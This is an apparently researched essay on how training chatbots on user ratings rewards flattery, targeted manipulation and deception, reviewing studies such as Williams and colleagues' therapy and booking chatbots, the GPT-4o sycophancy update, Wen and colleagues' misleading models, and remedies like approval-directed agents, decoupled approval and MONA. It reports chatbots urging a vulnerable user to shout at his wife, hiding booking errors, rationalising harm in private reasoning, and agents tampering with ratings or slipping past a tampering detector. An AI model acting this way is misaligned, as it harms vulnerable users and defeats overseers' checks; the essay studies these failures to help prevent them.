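Everyone who books a table through a chatbot has the same blind spot, but most people who ask for help with an addiction would not reward a chatbot for encouraging it. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into "gameable" users, who rated such encouragement highly, and others who preferred sound advice. The chatbot also saw notes from a simulated memory, which described the gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

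Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group and to treat the others properly. In a demonstration, the researchers gave it the same message twice from Mateo, a restaurant owner worried about losing his temper with his staff and his wife, and changed only the character traits in the notes about him. The chatbot offered to help Mateo find the causes of his anger when the notes described him as independent, but told him to shout at his staff and wife more when they described him as gullible.

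In the revised version of the paper, Williams and colleagues (2025) say that this result is to be expected, because a chatbot can get the highest possible score only by giving each group what it rewards. How far a system will go depends on how well it can tell the groups apart. Let p be the probability that a user is gameable, given everything the chatbot knows about her. A harmful reply raises the expected rating if

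p × (gain with a gameable user) > (1 − p) × (loss with any other user).

If the only information is the base rate of 2 per cent, the gain would have to be more than 49 times the loss. If a note reliably identifies gameable users, p is close to 1 for those users and almost any gain is enough.

Williams and colleagues also tested how the chatbot recognises gameable users, who made up half of the users in these tests. In one test the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the others. The chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than it had from the notes about gullibility. The researchers suggest that describing someone as gullible may make a safety-trained model more careful at first. In the hardest tests, the opening messages differed only subtly or not at all, so the chatbot had to rely on the user's second message. It behaved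 harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent of those with other users, so its recognition errors also harmed users who would have rated good advice highly. Because half of the users were gameable, these tests don't show what happens when such users are both rare and hard to recognise.

The share of such users may also matter less than their number. In a summary on the forum LessWrong, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs*, the researchers argue that a model can learn to talk about Paris without 5 per cent of its training data being about Paris. On a service with millions of users, 2 per cent is a lot of people. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), which studied deliberate attacks, found that a small number of malicious ratings was enough to put incorrect information into a model's answers, even though the attackers could only rate existing replies.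 Other users received the incorrect information too, whereas the therapy chatbot behaved harmfully only towards the group whose ratings had taught it to.

Targeting also makes the problem harder to detect. Williams and colleagues ran their models through public tests for sycophancy and toxic language. One sycophancy test measures how much a model's accuracy on quiz questions shifts when the user suggests an answer. The original Llama scored 0.14, where lower is better, and the chatbot trained with 2 per cent gameable users scored 0.13. Their toxicity scores were 0.12 and 0.10 respectively. Nothing in the test questions suggested a gameable user, so the chatbot answered much as it had before training.

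### Safety data and a model judge

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first mixed examples of harmless behaviour from two public datasets into every round of training. In therapy talk this did little to reduce the harm, even when the examples made up three quarters of the training data. It did improve the test scores, lowering the quiz measure to 0.06 and toxicity to 0.04. A developer who relied on those tests would have concluded that the chatbot was safer than the original model, although it still encouraged vulnerable users in harmful habits.

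The second remedy used another model, GPT-4o-mini, as a judge that could veto conversations before the chatbot trained on them. The researchers tried giving the judge a plain instruction to find harmful behaviour, a longer set of principles, and a five-point scale with a veto for any score above 2. They also tried training the chatbot on the vetoed conversations as bad examples. Vetoes often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best.

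In booking help, the vetoes changed how the chatbot deceived users. One user planning to attend a film festival had wondered whether subtitles would be tiring. With ordinary training, the chatbot hid the booking system's error and made up dates and a price. With vetoes, it hid the error by agreeing that subtitles can be tiring and suggesting that the user try a shorter film before buying a ticket. A user would discover a lie about a booking when she arrived and had no seat, but if the chatbot talks her out of going, she may never learn that the booking system was down.

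The filter failed in two ways. In booking help and advice on actions, GPT-4o-mini missed much of the harm, even though it could see the booking errors and the researchers had told it that hiding them was deceptive. In therapy talk and political questions, it removed most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot learned to produce them anyway. The filter left only borderline replies to train on, and the more indulgent of these still got better ratings. The researchers suggest that the chatbot extrapolated from those small differences to replies the filter would have blocked.

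If they are right, removing every harmful example from the training data isn't enough. A developer would also have to make sure that slightly worse replies don't consistently get better ratings than other acceptable ones, which is much harder to check. A veto changes which conversations the chatbot learns from, but it doesn't change the users' preferences, so the remaining ratings still favour the same kinds of reply. GPT-4o-mini also made most of the study's measurements, so harm it can't detect may be missing from the results too.

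### What the written reasoning reveals

The same ratings could produce a chatbot that represents the user as someone to influence, or one that has only learned which replies go with which users. Williams and colleagues looked for evidence by having a therapy chatbot write out its reasoning in a private scratchpad before it replied. Ten per cent of the simulated users in its training were gameable, and it had never used a scratchpad in training. The prompt told it to keep asking why it wanted what it wanted.

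With one gameable user, a recovering addict afraid of losing his job, the chatbot wrote that it should validate his beliefs to keep him coming back, and planned not to mention the negative consequences of his addiction. When the notes about him listed different character traits, it planned to warn him about relapse. The researchers found only rare cases in which the chatbot planned harm without appealing to the user's welfare. It far more often argued that the harmful advice was good for him, misreading the facts where necessary. In one test, the prompt stated that thousands of doctors were certain the user would die painfully if he took the drug. The chatbot still recommended it, reasoning that "the doctors are wrong, and I am right".

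Williams and colleagues call this RL-induced motivated reasoning, after people's habit of building a case for what they already want to do. It makes a manipulative model harder to catch by reading its reasoning, because a reader would mostly find sincere-sounding concern for the user rather than a plan to exploit him.

The scratchpads contain some evidence that the chatbot represents the user as someone to influence. It sometimes cited the right reason for treating gameable users differently, although nobody had trained it to explain itself. When the researchers confronted it about this, it usually either refused to go on or said that it had tailored its replies. But this evidence should be read with caution, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. The chatbot's stated motive of keeping users coming back can't be a simple report of what training rewarded,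 since each therapy conversation ended after one reply. The favourite-colour test also shows that the chatbot could learn whom to target from a detail that has nothing to do with being easy to influence, since an association between red and encouragement would be enough.

In a talk on the study, *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll says that if users can be tricked into giving positive feedback, the system will try to trick them. The experiment doesn't establish that the chatbot aimed to trick anyone. A better test would be to tell a trained chatbot that someone with different standards will rate the conversation, while keeping the user's traits the same. The chatbot should adapt to the new rater if it reasons about who is rating it, and keep encouraging the user if it is following a learned habit.

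Evidence about models trained to reason at length before answering leaves a similar gap. Lang and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that o1, a reasoning model from 2024, sometimes knowingly gave incorrect information or left out something important. To show that it did so to get a better grade, researchers would need evidence that it considered the grader in its reasoning and that its answer changed when the grader did.

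Researchers can also measure a finished model's effect on people without determining what goes on inside it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments in which participants in the United States, Britain and India discussed public policy, finance or health with a model. The study separately measures how often the model uses manipulative techniques (propensity) and how far people's beliefs and decisions change (efficacy). Some of the decisions had real stakes. Williams and colleagues had to rely on a language model playing the user to assess efficacy. But such experiments don't show whether a model learned its techniques from ratings. Finding that out would require comparing the same model before and after training on the judgements of real people.

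## What real people's ratings have rewarded

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, which it had trained partly on real users' ratings. The updated model flattered people, and according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to curb the behaviour, and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

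### How ratings entered the GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short post of 29 April, attributes the model's sycophancy to an excessive focus on short-term feedback. In a longer account of 2 May, OpenAI says it trains its models with several reward signals at once, such as whether a reply is correct, safe and helpful and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data.

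Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs data probably increased the sycophancy further, because users sometimes prefer agreeable replies. OpenAI calls this an early assessment, and neither account compares the update with a version trained without the thumbs data. Users' ratings are therefore a likely cause of the sycophancy, but nobody outside the company can say how much of it they caused.

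Ratings also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI gave it to a small group of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. These users seemed to like it. The automated tests also looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because users had responded well. OpenAI was using thumbs ratings both to train the model and to check the result, and such a check can't catch a model that has learned to win thumbs-up ratings by flattery. Choosing between versions by users' responses also adds an outer loop of the kind that Krueger and colleagues tested.

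Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give testers' impressions more weight, and block a release over problems such as deception even when the A/B test results are good. It also promised to let users choose between personalities and to weigh their long-term satisfaction heavily.

The two accounts mostly describe pleasing, since the model agreed with what users already felt. They are evidence not only that ratings reward the wrong thing, but also that a deployed system moved towards what ratings reward. Neither account includes measurements of changes in users' beliefs or wants.

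### What Claude's users rated up and down

The AI company Anthropic has studied the users' side of such conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions conflict with her values. They define values as lasting principles rather than passing preferences.

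A transcript rarely reveals what a person values, so the researchers mainly measured whether a conversation could disempower its user. They also looked for signs that it had, such as a user acting on a false belief or expressing regret. To see how users rated such conversations, they drew a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The baseline is the share of thumbs-up ratings in the whole sample.

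| Type of distortion | What gives a conversation the potential for it | Thumbs-up rate with moderate or severe potential | Thumbs-up rate when it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | It could lead the user to false beliefs | Above baseline | Above baseline |
| Value judgment | The user hands moral judgements to the chatbot | Above baseline | Well below baseline |
| Action | The user hands over decisions or actions that involve her values | Above baseline | Well below baseline |

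The split in the last column depends on whether users noticed the harm. In one group of about 50 cases of action distortion, people sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted. Many regretted it at once, and some said the message "wasn't me". Regret is also one of the main signs the researchers used to identify action and value-judgment distortion, so they were partly selecting unhappy users, who could be expected to give low ratings. A case could count as reality distortion without any regret, as long as the user adopted a false belief, such as that the police were watching her. She might then end a relationship or confront a supposed conspirator. Most of these users still held the belief when the conversation ended, and some thanked Claude for opening their eyes.

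When AI systems distorted users' view of reality, they usually began by pleasing the user and went on to mislead them. Most often, they flattered users by agreeing with what the users already suspected, and they rarely made things up outright. Users asked for confirmation, received it, and built further claims on it, and most of these conversations escalated.

Value-judgment distortion comes closest of the three to changing what people want. In typical cases, users asked whether a partner was manipulative or whether they should leave, and accepted the verdict. But the transcripts don't record what these users valued beforehand, so a changed value looks the same as one the user already held and wanted endorsed. The researchers found no actual cases in the 1.5 million conversations, and the low ratings come from cases in the rated sample. With action distortion, the person's regret suggests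 that her wants had survived, since she judged the message by them and found it wrong.

All of this is rare. Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076 per cent of the 1.5 million conversations, actual reality distortion in 0.048 per cent and actual action distortion in 0.018 per cent. Sharma and colleagues regard the figures for actual distortion as lower bounds, because a user who regrets something a week later may never return to say so. The figures also depend on Claude Opus 4.5, the model that classified the conversations. More than 95 per cent of its classifications were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

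The association between distortion and high ratings doesn't prove that distortion caused them. People choose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. However, Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern across all subject areas, so the association isn't simply due to people rating conversations about relationships more generously than those about software.

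Sharma and colleagues also partly tested whether such ratings would affect a developer's training. They took a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, sampled 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used the reward model to pick the best from a growing number of them. If the reward model favoured disempowering replies, their share among the winners would have risen as the number of candidates grew, but it barely changed.

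The bias in raw thumbs ratings was therefore not strong in this reward model, but the model didn't correct the behaviour either. In the rated sample, conversations with disempowering potential became more common over the year, particularly after May 2025. Training on ratings may have caused this, but the mix of users who give feedback may also have changed, or people may have become more willing to confide in Claude. The researchers can't separate these explanations. The study provides good evidence of an incentive in users' feedback but little evidence about whether Claude learned to act on it.

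### Flattery tested by experiment

Random assignment removes the concern that people who choose to rate may differ from those who don't. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments about quarrels, with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants read about somebody else's dispute and a chatbot's reply, and answered as if the dispute were theirs. In the other, they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half the chatbots took the user's side.

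On a seven-point scale, people who got the flattering chatbot rated themselves as more in the right, by about 2 points when the disputes were written for them and 1 point when the disputes were their own. They were also less willing to apologise or repair the relationship, by 1.45 and 0.49 points respectively. Yet in both experiments they rated the quality of the flattering replies about 9 per cent higher, trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. The effects held across personality, demographics and attitudes to AI, so gullible users alone don't account for them.

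The participants' willingness to apologise may have changed only because they changed their minds about who was right, just as Alice wants the burger once she believes it is harmless. Cheng and colleagues found that the flattering chatbot mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. If that explains the change, the participants could have cared about a friend as much as ever, but the chatbot gave them fewer reasons to act on that concern. The result is best read as flattery leading people to a more one-sided view of the facts rather than changing what they wanted.

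Both experiments compare a flattering chatbot with a critical one, and neither includes people who talked to no chatbot. The gap may therefore come from flattery influencing people, critical replies making them doubt themselves, or both.

No chatbot in these experiments learned from the participants' ratings, so the experiments show only an incentive in the feedback. Cheng and colleagues also surveyed 11 widely used models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. When the community on a Reddit forum had judged the writer of a post to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time. One would expect this behaviour if developers had trained the models on such preferences, but the survey doesn't show whether any stage of training caused it.

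### Evaluators who approved more wrong answers

In an earlier study, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models of about seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) against automatic stand-ins for human judgement. The models had to answer a question about a long passage and argue for the answer, or write a program. Both tasks had known answers, so the researchers could compare what evaluators believed with what was true. They paid 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge answers from before and after training, with three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program.

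| Task and reward used in training | Rise in approval, percentage points | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on public votes between chatbots | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

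Accuracy hardly changed, so the extra approval was mostly unearned. The trained reading model invented more convincing quotations and statistics and stopped contradicting itself when it defended a wrong answer. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the tests evaluators thought of. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the benchmark's own tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem looked worse but passed 58.3 per cent of the benchmark's tests. Evaluators spent at least as long on the trained models' answers, so they had not become lazy. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the resulting model's wrong answers misled people far less often.

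Here a trained system did mislead in the strict sense, but the experiment may be weak evidence about ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the code cut the passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to roughly the first 480. They estimate that 86 to 88 per cent of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward models were given no passage at all, so they couldn't check whether an answer was right. As a result, training could mainly improve how plausible the reading model's arguments were.

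Chandna and colleagues repeated the version with public votes, but used full passages, a newer model and written reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, and the gap between reward and accuracy that had worried Wen and colleagues did not appear. When they cut the passages short again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but it still didn't gain reward while losing accuracy. So the missing text explains why the model failed to improve, but some of the original effect may have depended on the older model or the way it answered.

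The critique also has gaps. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations, and they retrained no models for programming, where the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. The original researchers replied that the judge's limited information was part of the design, since real evaluators also lack time and context. Some do, and Lang and colleagues' theory predicts trouble for them. But a developer would normally make sure that the model can read the passage it is asked about. The experiment is best read as showing what approval training can do when almost nobody in the process can check the answer.

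Carroll had also worked on the simulated-ratings experiment, and he and his co-authors still accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They doubt whether the incentive has this effect in standard training on paid annotators' judgements, which they distinguish from training on users' ratings. The GPT-4o update involved users' ratings. Unlike a paid annotator, a user who asks whether he was right to shout at his brother has a personal stake in the answer he rates.

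### Ratings given after the outcome

Many of these ratings came too early. The person who sent Claude's message regretted it soon afterwards, and a user who follows bad advice may discover the problem within a week. Some argue that collecting ratings later would largely remove the incentive to please and mislead.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, give this idea a precise form. Let s be the state of the world after a conversation and z the user's state of mind. Write V(s, z) for the value, by her own preferences, of what will follow if the world is in state s and she acts on z. A rating at the end of the conversation then reflects

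E[V(s, z)], with s drawn from what she now believes.

The chatbot can raise this by making her beliefs rosier. A hindsight rating replaces her beliefs with a model of the world that has not seen the conversation:

E[V(s, z)], with s drawn from the world model.

Her state of mind still matters because it affects what she does. But a false belief about a product no longer raises the estimate of how well the product will serve her. The world model may be wrong, but the chatbot gains nothing by lying to her about it, because the model's errors don't depend on what the chatbot tells her.

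Liang and colleagues tested this with chatbots that advised on shopping, restaurants and university courses. In training, a language model played both the customer and the judge. In the shopping task, the chatbot could see each product's features but the customer could not. When the judge rated each conversation immediately, satisfaction rose during training while the customer's actual benefit fell, and one trained chatbot falsely claimed that two televisions had 8K screens. When the judge saw a simulated outcome of the purchase before rating, the chatbot trained on those ratings said that none of the televisions had an 8K screen.

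Two hundred people were then given shopping tasks with one of the two kinds of chatbot. At the end of the conversation, they rated the chatbot trained on immediate ratings 3.74 on a five-point scale and the one trained on hindsight 3.69. After buyers learned whether their purchase met the requirement, the ratings were 2.65 for the first chatbot and 3.71 for the second. Benefit was scored from −1 for an unsuitable purchase, through 0 for buying nothing, to 1 for the cheapest suitable product. It averaged −0.16 with the first chatbot and 0.43 with the second. The regret rate, the share of buyers who chose to return the item, was 64 per cent with the first and 23 per cent with the second. An A/B test using only end-of-conversation ratings would have found almost no difference between the two.

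This is the clearest evidence here of a trained system misleading real people in a way that better feedback prevents, although the system learned from simulated judges' ratings. This evidence also fits the finding that Claude's users gave low ratings when they regretted what they had done. A later rating is much better than an early one when a person learns the facts and still wants the same things.

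Users sometimes don't discover that a chatbot has misled them. In Liang and colleagues' human study, people who bought nothing received no further information, so someone whom the chatbot had talked out of a good purchase had no reason to give it a lower rating. The simulated user who decided against the film festival was in the same position. Reality distortion is even harder for users to detect, because they may take later events as confirmation of a false belief. In the conversations that Sharma and colleagues describe, people who believed they were being watched treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof. They would probably still give the chatbot a positive rating if asked again a month later.

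The delay must also be long enough for the harm to occur. The simulated transplant patient's rating was retrospective, but it came before any medical consequences.

Delaying the rating doesn't solve the problem of an assistant changing what the person wants. Liang and colleagues avoid this problem by assigning each shopper a requirement and defining benefit by preferences that the chatbot cannot alter. Alice's assistant, however, can alter her preferences. If it has soothed her into contentment with fast food, her rating six months later will reflect that contentment. Waiting moves the target towards the final objective, but a system can still gain by shaping the person's state at the end. Cheng and colleagues collected their ratings straight after the conversation, so their study doesn't show whether a participant who never apologised would later blame the chatbot or feel glad to be rid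 of the friend.

OpenAI's promise to weight long-term satisfaction has the same weakness if it means training on how satisfied users are after months of use. A longer horizon can strengthen a system's incentive to change what users want, as it did in the recommender simulation. Simulated outcomes avoid this problem for a television, because the simulator can look up the resolution. For a quarrel between friends, the simulator would have to predict how the user will feel about losing the friend. The developer would still have to decide whether to score that loss by what she wanted before the conversation or by what she wants after it.

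## Agents that consult the judge before they act

Rating an action later gives the judge more facts, but it also gives the system more time to influence her. In *Approval directed agents* (2014), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed an agent that, before acting, estimates the rating the judge would give each available action if she considered it at length. The agent then takes the action with the highest estimate. In one version, it estimates how the judge would rate the action from 0 to 1 if she understood the situation and had a few hours to decide.

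### Approval before and after the action

Suppose Alice's assistant has two plans for the coming month. It could soothe her health worries until she is content with fast food, or it could help her shop and cook. The ratings are invented for illustration.

| Plan | Alice's rating now | Alice's rating afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Soothe her until she is content with fast food | 2 | 10 |
| Help her shop and cook | 7 | 7 |

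An agent that maximises the rating Alice will give afterwards soothes her, because she would then rate soothing 10 and helping her cook 7. An approval-directed agent helps her cook, because she would now rate that 7 and soothing 2. Both agents may predict equally well that a soothed Alice would be delighted, but her delight matters to the approval-directed agent only if Alice, as she is today, would care about it. If R(a, θ) is the rating she gives action a in her current cognitive state θ, and θ′ is the state that a would leave her in, the first agent maximises R(a, θ′) and the second maximises R(a, θ).

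An approval-directed assistant does what its overseer would approve of, so if Alice oversees it and wrongly believes that fruit juice is good for her, it buys juice. A chess program built this way would play the moves its overseer thinks are good, so its strength would be limited by whichever of them is worse at chess. Christiano accepts these limits because he expects the agent's failures to be mild. If the overseer rates actions carelessly, the agent will act carelessly, whereas a system with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the mistake from its overseer.

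The agent consults the overseer's current opinion before each decision. If Alice takes up running and wants bigger meals, her ratings change. They also change if the agent's earlier actions altered her tastes. The agent didn't choose those actions for that purpose, but they partly shaped the opinions it now consults.

Christiano's overseer is also slightly idealised, since she has time to think. He worries that thinking for a very long time might change what a person cares about. He thinks a few hours at a desk under normal conditions are close enough to ordinary life to avoid this.

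Christiano also sketches a version that learns from examples. The overseer can rate any past action at any later time, and the agent predicts the rating for each action it could take now. The overseer may give a rating after the agent has changed her. Christiano argues that the agent would still not try to manipulate her, because it only predicts her ratings and doesn't act to bring them about. But he points out that the predictions depend on what the agent expects itself to do. An assistant that expected to soothe Alice could predict a high rating for soothing and then soothe her for that reason. He would not use this version when the stakes are high.

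### Judging a plan by the present evaluator

In *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018), Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, compared Christiano's proposal with the fix for a simpler problem. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent acts to maximise the reward it predicts, so it has an incentive to hack whatever supplies the reward. Demski calls this the easy problem of wireheading. The fix is what he calls an observation-utility agent, which evaluates plans with its current utility function. A plan to rewrite that function so that everything scores 100 then scores badly, because the current function places no value on higher scores later.

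The hard problem arises when the utility function measures how much a person likes a plan, because the agent can usually manipulate that measure. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, compares an agent that maximises the output of a utility function, and so will edit the function, with one that maximises a human's evaluation, and so will manipulate the human. In both cases, the solution is to judge the plan with the evaluator as it is before the plan begins. The current Alice gives a low rating to a plan to brainwash her, just as the current utility function gives a low score to a plan to rewrite it.

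Byrnes finds the same pattern in human pride. Someone who prides himself on honesty usually admires a person who values it. He would love her praise but wouldn't trick her into giving it, because when he considers the trick, he imagines her disapproval, and that immediately counts against the plan. Byrnes concludes that this way of choosing is compatible with general intelligence. He concedes that other motives can outweigh it, and he offers no design for building it into a machine.

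Byrnes takes two difficulties from Demski. An agent may need to evaluate billions or trillions of plans, far more than people could rate, so it needs a learned stand-in for the judge, which can err. The judge's knowledge also limits the agent. An agent working on a new technology may consider ideas that the judge has never heard of, and a faithful copy of her opinions can't show whether those ideas are good. The parallel between the two repairs is weakest in implementation, because the machine already contains its present utility function but doesn't contain the present Alice.

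A reader of the essay suggested rewarding the agent for explanations that the simulated person can follow. This would let her judge more plans, but it would also reward explanations that merely persuade her.

### Searching for the best-rated proposal

Asking Alice first protects her against plans that she would recognise as manipulation, but not against plans whose descriptions she misunderstands. Suppose the assistant considers thousands of plans and finds a third, a "mindful eating programme" that would also leave her content with fast food. She would rate it 9 today because she misunderstands its appealing description, so the approval-directed agent picks it over the honest plan, which she would rate 7. The assistant has not changed what Alice wants before she rates the plan.

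The more plans an agent searches, the more likely it is to choose one that the judge overrates. Each rating reflects both the plan's merits and the judge's errors, so the plan with the highest of many ratings tends to have a large error in its favour. Christiano raises this worry in *In defense of maximization*. People use approval as a proxy for good consequences, and he expects the two to diverge at the extremes. The best-rated action may be one that the overseer is sure to misunderstand, and the most persuasive argument may exploit her weaknesses. In the most extreme case, just viewing a proposal might compromise her computer and give the agent control of the ratings.

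Christiano nevertheless thinks the problem is probably manageable. He imagines a system that usually acts without human involvement, while an overseer reviews a small share of its actions before they happen. The system always chooses the action the overseer would rate highest if she reviewed it. Christiano says he has no credible, concrete scenario in which maximising approval causes special trouble, and he thinks the available safeguards are plausibly sufficient. He would still be more comfortable with a system that did not use its ingenuity to exploit its users.

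In his 2014 essay, Christiano suggests getting one by making the agent's internal steps approval-directed too. The agent would then run a calculation only if the overseer would approve of running it. Alice would not approve of a search for descriptions that confuse her, so the assistant would never find the third plan. This is the best answer to the objection, but it requires an overseer who can judge the internal steps of the search. In a neural network, these steps are calculations that no overseer can read as proposals. Christiano thinks the biggest open question is whether approval can organise a system's internal behaviour.

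### Live, frozen and retrained judges

The judge an agent consults may be a person or a reward model. Developers can freeze a reward model's parameters or retrain it on new ratings, and this choice determines what the agent can influence.

| Judge | What the agent can change | How a bad action can still rate well |
|---|---|---|
| A person who reads each proposal | Her beliefs and mood as she reads | The proposal persuades, confuses or overwhelms her |
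| A frozen reward model | Nothing in the judge | The model predicts her ratings wrongly |
| A retrained reward model | The people whose ratings train its next version | The model repeats their altered judgements or makes new errors |

Consulting a live judge is itself a way of influencing her. A proposal that frightens Alice can change the state she is in when she rates it, even if the assistant never carries it out.

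If the model is frozen, the assistant can't raise the score for fast food by soothing Alice. The repaired recommender worked the same way, since it earned reward for clicks predicted from the original user. The agent can still exploit the model's errors. Sharma and colleagues found little sign of this when they used a fixed reward model to choose among 32 replies, but that is a far smaller search than reinforcement learning. A frozen model also becomes outdated when people change for reasons of their own.

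Retraining the model can correct both faults, but it also lets the agent's influence on the people who supply the ratings affect the model again. If Alice now likes fast food because the assistant soothed her, her new ratings train the model to score fast food highly. Whether the assistant has an incentive to bring this about depends on how far into the future its training counts scores. If developers train each version only on scores from the current model, the assistant gains nothing from improving its scores under the next model. But the new ratings still reflect past influence, and if developers keep whichever version later scores best, that selection can reward influence.

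### Decoupled approval

A live judge is vulnerable partly because the agent can act before the rating arrives, and the action can then affect the rating. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) start from a remedy in which the agent describes every action to a human and waits for a score before taking it. They consider this impractical, and their own method gets a similar result without the wait because the agent takes one action and learns from the rating of another.

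At each step, the algorithm does the following:

1. It observes the current situation, s.
2. It draws two actions independently from its current policy, an action a to carry out and an action k to ask about.
3. It carries out a, which may change the judge or the channel that delivers her rating.
4. It receives a rating of k, which the effects of a may have distorted.
5. It makes k more likely in future if the rating is high, and leaves the probability of a alone unless a happens to be the same action.

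Suppose that flattery puts Alice in a good mood, and she then adds 10 points to whatever she rates next. Otherwise, she would give flattery 0 and a meal plan 5. The assistant currently chooses each half the time. If Alice rates what it has just done, flattery gets 0 + 10 = 10 and the meal plan gets 5, so the assistant learns to flatter. With decoupled approval, the action she rates is chosen independently of the action the assistant has just taken. Half of her ratings of each action therefore follow flattery, which adds 5 points on average to both. Flattery gets 5 and the meal plan gets 10, so the assistant learns to offer meal plans.

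The proof is the same calculation in general form. Let δ(s, k) be the judge's undistorted rating and c the distortion that follows from a. Write g(k) for the adjustment to the policy's parameters that makes k more likely. The average update is

E[(δ(s, k) + c) g(k)] = E[δ(s, k) g(k)] + E[c] × E[g(k)].

The second term splits into two factors because the algorithm draws a and k independently. E[g(k)] is zero because the probabilities of all actions must add up to 1, so the adjustments cancel on average. The second term is therefore zero, and on average the policy changes as it would with undistorted ratings.

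The proof assumes that the distortion adds the same amount to every answer's rating. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real settings. It fails when an action specifically raises its own rating, which they call self-aggrandising. Flattery that lifts Alice's mood fits the assumption, but an argument that burgers are harmless does not, because it raises her ratings of burgers and not of salads. So the guarantee doesn't cover most changes in what a person wants.

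The method may still help in such cases. Suppose arguing for burgers raises Alice's rating from 0 to 10, but only on questions about burgers, and the effect wears off before the next decision. If the assistant makes the argument with probability p, burgers score 10p on average, while the meal plan scores 5. Burgers score higher only if the assistant already argues for them more than half the time. Uesato and colleagues suggest that such guarantees may hold as long as self-aggrandising actions are rare. But if Alice's new taste lasts, she will rate burgers highly on later days whatever the assistant does first.

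Tests of the method used REALab, where an agent collects apples in a simulated building. Small apples are worth 1 point, and a large one worth 10 lies behind a door that the agent can unlock by standing on a sensor. The gap between two blocks records each rating, so the agent can change its rating by pushing or throwing a block. The judge was a network trained with access to the true rewards, and it did not penalize touching the blocks. An episode counted as tampering if the observed rating ever differed from the true one by more than 10.

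| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a learned penalty for tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
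| Ordinary reinforcement learning with incorruptible rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

Policy gradients adjust the probabilities of actions directly, as in the steps above. With this method, decoupling reduced tampering to 6 per cent, the same as for an agent whose rewards the blocks could not affect. But one-step optimisation of approval accounted for most of the improvement. Agents that learned from approval of their own actions tampered when they came across the blocks on their way to the apples, but didn't go looking for them.

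The penalty backfired. Its detector reliably caught tampering by an agent that had not trained against it, but an agent trained against it learned to nudge the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46 per cent of episodes.

Each result averages only two training runs, and the judge was accurate by design. A human judge would also find decoupled questions harder, because she would have to imagine the results of actions the agent didn't take.

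### MONA

MONA, which stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, develops the one-step part of this idea. It targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gains an undeserved reward through a plan that needs at least two of its steps to work. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent chooses its action at step i to maximise

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …],

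where γ sets the weight of later rewards. A MONA agent maximises

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ).

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the judge's estimate of how much the action will help later. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways the judge expects to be useful. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the true long-term value of continuing with an expert's policy, the MONA agent does at least as well as one that imitates the expert.

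The safety argument uses the criterion that an incentive to control something requires a causal path through it to the agent's utility.

```
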